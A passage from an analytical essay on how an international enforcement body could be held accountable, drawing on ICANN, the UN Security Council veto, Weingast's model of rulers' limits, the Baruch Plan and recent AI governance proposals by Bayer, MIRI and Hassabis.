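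Because the community has never used its power to dismiss the board, it is unclear whether that power made the board behave well or whether the procedure is too demanding for anyone to try. ICANN is also easy to correct because it has no weapons, Californian courts can enforce its bylaws, and the 12 organisations that run the root servers could publish someone else's list. The model enforcer could copy the petition, the caretaker budget and the interim leadership directly. A second organisation could realistically take over the inspectorate if it kept a current copy of the files and could hire the staff, but transferring the weapons would depend on whether the people who hold them cooperated.

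### When the overseen can veto reform

Unlike ICANN's board, which has no vote on its own recall, each of the UN's five permanent members can block any change to its own position. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, no amendment takes effect until all five have ratified it, so a single permanent member could keep the veto in place even if the other 192 current members agreed to abolish it. Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter, but its proposals need the same ratifications, and no such conference has ever met.

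Pressure has worked on smaller matters. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. It gave seats to new states and left the privileges of the permanent five intact.

Large states might refuse to join a single enforcer without similar protection. Its founders could give them a say in changes to the charter, through weighted votes or a high majority. They should not give any state a veto on its own removal, and the enforcer's officers should have no vote on correcting it.

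ICANN has a similar but milder weakness. The community cannot change the protected bylaws unless three quarters of the board first approve the change. It can, however, replace the board and try again, whereas nobody can replace the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

### Why rulers obey limits

A recall vote has no effect if the enforcement arm keeps obeying the old council. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, examines why anyone in power accepts rules that allow their removal. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. If he abuses one group and both resist, he loses power. If only the victims resist, they suffer for it and the abuse succeeds. He can therefore abuse one group indefinitely by leaving the other alone or sharing the proceeds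 with it.

Limits on a ruler hold when each group expects the other to defend it and both agree on which acts break those limits. People usually disagree about what a ruler may do, so in Weingast's account a constitution or pact helps by setting out one set of limits that everyone can recognise. His main example is seventeenth-century England. The Crown acted against one party, the Whigs, while the other, the Tories, stood by. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to replace him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed acts no king could commit, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. The history fits the model, but Weingast used it as an illustration, and it does not rule out other explanations.

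An invented example shows why clarity matters. Suppose a bloc of states that resists the enforcer gains 1 if enough others join in and loses 3 if they do not, while staying quiet is worth 0. If the probability of enough support is *p*, resisting has an expected value of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

Seven of the ten supplier blocs described earlier must stop deliveries before the enforcer gives way, so each bloc needs at least six of the other nine to join it. If the charter requires only that force be "reasonable", perhaps each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a particular strike as a breach. The chance that at least six do is then about 73 per cent, which is just too low, so every bloc stays quiet even though most of them think the enforcer has broken the rules. If the charter instead defines any strike without 12 recorded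 votes as a breach, each bloc might have a 95 per cent chance of recognising one, and the chance that at least six do rises to 99.9 per cent.

Even a bloc that recognises the breach will do nothing if it expects the others to do nothing. Each bloc has to know that the others have seen the breach and will act. Public logs help because all 190 governments see a missing entry at the same time and know that the others have seen it. A rule that halts deliveries automatically helps more, because a bloc then has to break the charter to stay out of the response.

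The enforcer could respond as Weingast's ruler does, by buying the loyalty of some blocs. Suppose ignoring a recall is worth 1 to it, and each bloc's loyalty costs 0.2. If it buys four blocs, the other six know they are too few to stop it, so they keep supplying it. The enforcer pays 0.8 and comes out 0.2 ahead. The charter could make this more expensive by making the enforcer depend on supplies from more blocs, or by letting five blocs cut off something essential. The second change would also make it easier to stop an honest enforcer.

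All of this assumes that the enforcer needs its supporters, as Weingast's ruler does. An enforcer with its own factories and autonomous weapons would not need them.

### The coalition that is strong enough

Any coalition able to defeat a captured enforcer could also defeat an honest one, and then build whatever the charter bans. If the enforcer were strong enough to defeat every coalition, nobody could correct it.

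Cutting off the enforcer's supplies is better than fighting it, because a coalition can do so without keeping a large army. It also lets the designer rely on blocs being more willing to stop a captured enforcer than to break the ban. Suppose each of the ten blocs has a 90 per cent chance of acting against a captured enforcer and a 10 per cent chance of wanting to break the ban. If the blocs decide independently, the chance that at least seven would act against a captured enforcer is 98.7 per cent, while the chance that at least seven want to break the ban is about one in 110,000. To keep the blocs' motives as independent as possible, the designer can put rivals in different blocs and ensure that no region has enough blocs to act alone.

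They would not stay separate for long once the enforcer stopped. A government that does not want the weapon may start building it because it fears that its neighbour has. The inspectors should therefore keep working through any pause in enforcement, with their own money and transport, so that governments can see that nobody has begun. A broad majority that really wanted the weapon would still get it. Preventing that too would require an enforcer that most of the world could not remove.

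How long members can safely pause the enforcer also depends on how quickly a violator could build the banned weapon. If the weapon takes 18 months to build and the enforcement arm needs one month to start up again, a violator gains little from a two-month pause. If advanced AI lets a laboratory finish the weapon in six weeks, the same pause is long enough to defeat the enforcer's purpose, and members would have to correct the enforcer while it was still running.

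## Judging four proposals by these tests

The model enforcer is invented, but people have proposed bodies with some of its powers. Four of these proposals, written between 1946 and 2026, differ widely in what the bodies would control and who would control them.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, asked a new UN commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* suggests a body, started by the European Union, that would license access to the riskiest AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty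 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It aims to halt progress towards AI far better than people at all mental work. In July 2026 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, called for an American body to test the most advanced models before release (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

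The table covers six questions about each proposal. The questions about appointments and the strongest member are based on "Preventing capture by outside factions", and the question about removal is based on "Correcting or removing the enforcer". The others come from the sections on open checking, remedies and expiry dates.

| Question | Baruch, 1946 | Bayer, 2025 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Hassabis, 2026 |
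|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | No rule | Open nominations for working groups, but no rule for the top posts | The United States and China, jointly | No rule, though most of the board would be independent |
| Who audits it? | No rule | Independent reviewers, with public results | The United States and China, which receive all its information | The US government |
| Who can appeal? | No rule | Anyone with a stake, to a body Bayer does not name | Any member, to the United States and China | No rule, but brokers can appeal against FINRA |
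| Who can remove its leaders? | No rule | No rule | The United States and China can recall the chief administrator, but nobody can remove them | No rule |
| When does it end? | No date | No date | No date, though members can leave after 12 months' notice | No date |
| What restrains the strongest member? | Dangerous plants in many countries | Rotating seats, and limits on each type of member | The other superpower's veto | Its own courts and voters |

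None of these bodies would fully be a single enforcer. Baruch's Authority would have had a monopoly but no army, the MIRI draft leaves the use of force to its members, and the other two would control only access to a market or a register. A weaker body needs fewer restraints, so a blank in its column of the table matters less.

### The Baruch Plan

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the scheme grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Authority would manage dangerous plants, license harmless ones, control the world's uranium and thorium, and hold the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it would recognise misuse.

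Baruch himself emphasised punishment. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

The strongest restraint on the Authority would have been the provision that dangerous activities "should be distributed throughout the world". Baruch also wanted no central stockpiles. A faction that took over the headquarters would still have needed to control plants in many other countries, whose governments could have surrounded the plants with troops. Baruch said a charter would set out the Authority's limitations, but he proposed hardly any himself.

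The Soviet Union asked who would hold the majority once the veto was gone, and its representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the Baruch Plan on 24 July 1946. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), published on the Russian site Nuremberg.media, explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States clearly had the majority. The commission's own vote on 30 December supports this. It adopted the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946).

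Suppose the Authority had also had 12 voting members and decided by simple majority. The Soviet Union would have needed six votes to block a punishment and could have counted on two. Two votes would have been enough only if decisions required 11 of the 12, a rule close to the veto Baruch was trying to abolish, since any other two members could also have protected a violator.

The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Until then, the strongest member would have kept the only atomic weapons. Gromyko's proposed treaty, reported in a telegram by Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, would have banned atomic weapons and required the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had.

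The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets used it in June 1948 to block a resolution endorsing the commission's work, and they tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's defenders can fairly say that he offered an outline and invited other countries to criticise it, and that the blanks in the table were left for a charter that was never written. A better voting rule might not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents on the subject, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to the talks but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable.

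### Bayer's licensing body

Bayer calls the proposed organisation "minimalist but enforceable". Its only task would be to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because countries disagree about them. States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would have equal representation.

The organisation would enforce its rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software use an AI model running on its developer's computers. High-risk models would need a registered API, and a developer or customer who broke the rules could lose access keys or a place on the register. Bayer hopes this would work without any state having to use force.

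Bayer pays more attention to capture than the other three authors do, and names powerful states and leading AI companies as the most likely to capture the enforcer. The best safeguard in Bayer's proposal is a rule that decisions, audit results and enforcement actions "must all be publicly visible and subject to independent review". Seats would rotate, and anyone with a stake could appeal. States could veto the founding standards but not acts of enforcement, so no state could use a veto to shield a violator, as permanent members of the Security Council can.

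The proposal has no procedure for dismissing the organisation's leaders and no end date. The lack of a dismissal procedure is surprising, because Bayer takes ICANN as one of the models, and ICANN's bylaws set out the steps for recalling its board. It matters more because Bayer expects that the organisation could later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance, which would widen its narrow mandate while nobody could replace its leaders.

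Balancing votes among types of member does not balance them among countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four groups has a quarter of the votes, and that Americans fill 60 per cent of the company seats, 50 per cent of the research seats and 40 per cent of the civil society seats. Americans would then hold 37.5 per cent of all votes even if the US government held none. They would not always vote together, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, but no other country would have nearly as large a bloc.

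The missing removal clause in Bayer's proposal is less dangerous because people can escape the organisation. Bayer lists the ways round it, including unregistered or copied APIs and systems that companies run privately, and treats them as weaknesses. These workarounds also let people avoid the organisation if it treats them unfairly. But reckless people can use them too, and a model that people can download and run themselves needs no API.

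### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several 2025 models exceeded. It requires members to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities and restricts research that would make powerful AI easier to build. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work.

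Article III contains the main restraint: "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." Neither superpower can therefore widen the rules alone or turn the technical body against the other. The Director-General can tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change sensibly lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The consensus rule also protects the United States and China, the two states most able to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Their draft instead requires the whole Council's consent, so either state could block an inspection of its own sites by withholding its vote. Neither could face a formal finding of violation without agreeing to it. At the illustrative risk used earlier of 1 per cent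 per state per year, the chance of at least one violation by two such states in 20 years would be 33 per cent.

Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, because their draft does not rely on the Council to catch the superpowers. Each superpower uses its own intelligence services for verification, and the technical body must give both everything it learns. Inspectors from both countries must also approve in writing every declared training run above 10²² operations, wherever it takes place. Two rivals have strong reasons to watch each other closely. If they stopped being rivals, though, they could collude, a risk Laffont warned of when two bodies supervise each other.

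Other members would depend heavily on that rivalry. They could join Council discussions by invitation, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a fairly large model might need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. If permission was refused and Brazil thought this unfair, it could take the dispute only to the Council. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to refer cases to the International Court of Justice, but their own article on disputes has no such provision.

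Leaving would not free Brazil either. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the 12-month notice period, and other states could still use force against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Article XII lets any member take such action, including cyberattacks and military strikes, without the Council's prior approval. Except in emergencies, a state must try sanctions and similar measures first. It must also publish its reasons, stop when the threat ends, and annex no territory. Other members agree not to retaliate against action that meets these conditions. The Council reviews each case afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it could condemn an Indian strike but could condemn an American one only if the United States agreed.

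Scher and colleagues reply that states already act to protect themselves, and that written conditions make the practice harder to abuse. Their precedents include the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Publicly stated reasons would help outsiders judge such an attack, but only smaller states would risk a penalty from the Council.

The draft also lets the Council recall the Director-General without stating grounds or holding a hearing. No government could force a recall alone, the way the United States in effect forced Bustani out of the chemical weapons organisation. But a second four-year term also needs both superpowers' consent, so a Director-General who hopes to be reappointed has reason to avoid offending either superpower.

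Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong argument for having the agreement, but it doesn't justify leaving out an outside judge, which would cost little compared with tracking the world's AI chips.

### Hassabis's American standards body

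The body Hassabis proposes would at first review models that companies volunteered, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests proved reliable, the most advanced models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States, wherever they were developed. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The proposal's most important restraint is its suggestion that the watchdog resemble "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from the brokers FINRA punishes, and can remove its directors for serious misconduct. Courts can then review the Commission's decisions. A law that copied all of this would settle how appeals and removal work, which Hassabis does not discuss in his essay.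 He adds in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members would have a majority on the board.

The companies tested by Hassabis's proposed body would probably provide most of its funding. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 20 per cent, four times the cap suggested earlier for any member of the model enforcer. They would also help write the first tests, although Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later. The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the firm it regulates. A coordinated slowdown would need particular care, since established companies could use it to hold back a newcomer. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), commenting on an earlier offer by AI companies, suggests involving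 governments and civil society in writing the standards.

Other countries would have a more basic complaint, that the strongest member would own the institution. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds it unclear why rivals, notably China, would heed an American body. China had spent the year building a rival governance body, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

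Some allies were more receptive, though not only to an American body. At a June lunch for leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US-led coalition to set AI rules. Canada agreed, but nothing binding followed, according to Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

In September Canada also joined 20 other countries and the European Commission in a statement asking UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The statement was not a reply to Hassabis. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An international body without the United States and China would have little power over the companies that build the most advanced models.

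Kellerman, in *AI*, gives the best defence of Hassabis's approach, which is that starting in one country is better than not starting. Only three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Courts, Congress and foreign regulators could also respond to an American regulator's mistakes, and a single global enforcer would lose these outside checks.

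Its reach is the weaker point, because a test for the American market would not stop someone abroad from downloading an open-source model. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could exist in such models, beyond any government's control.

### What can wait for a second treaty

A first treaty can't settle everything. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes and describe their own numbers as guesses. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA.

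Technical limits can be settled later, since members will have to revise them anyway. Rights of appeal and removal are harder to postpone, because the people they would restrain may be able to block them later. Congress could pass a law creating a right to appeal decisions made by Hassabis's body. Under the MIRI draft, changing the governing structure requires the consent of the United States and China, the two members that an outside judge would restrain most.

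The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how an end date can help weaker members. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely and obtained several promises, including one to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has still not come into force. Since 1995 the states without nuclear weapons have had no comparable vote to bargain with.

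The MIRI draft would have unlimited duration from the start, so its other members would never get even one vote on whether to extend it. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdrew and raced to build superintelligence, others might follow. An expiry date for the whole agreement could have the same effect. The drafters could avoid this by making the ban permanent but limiting the two-member Council to a 15-year term, renewable only by a majority of all members.

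The superpowers might refuse, but other members would have something to bargain with. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, the agreement works by controlling AI chips, and most of these come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.
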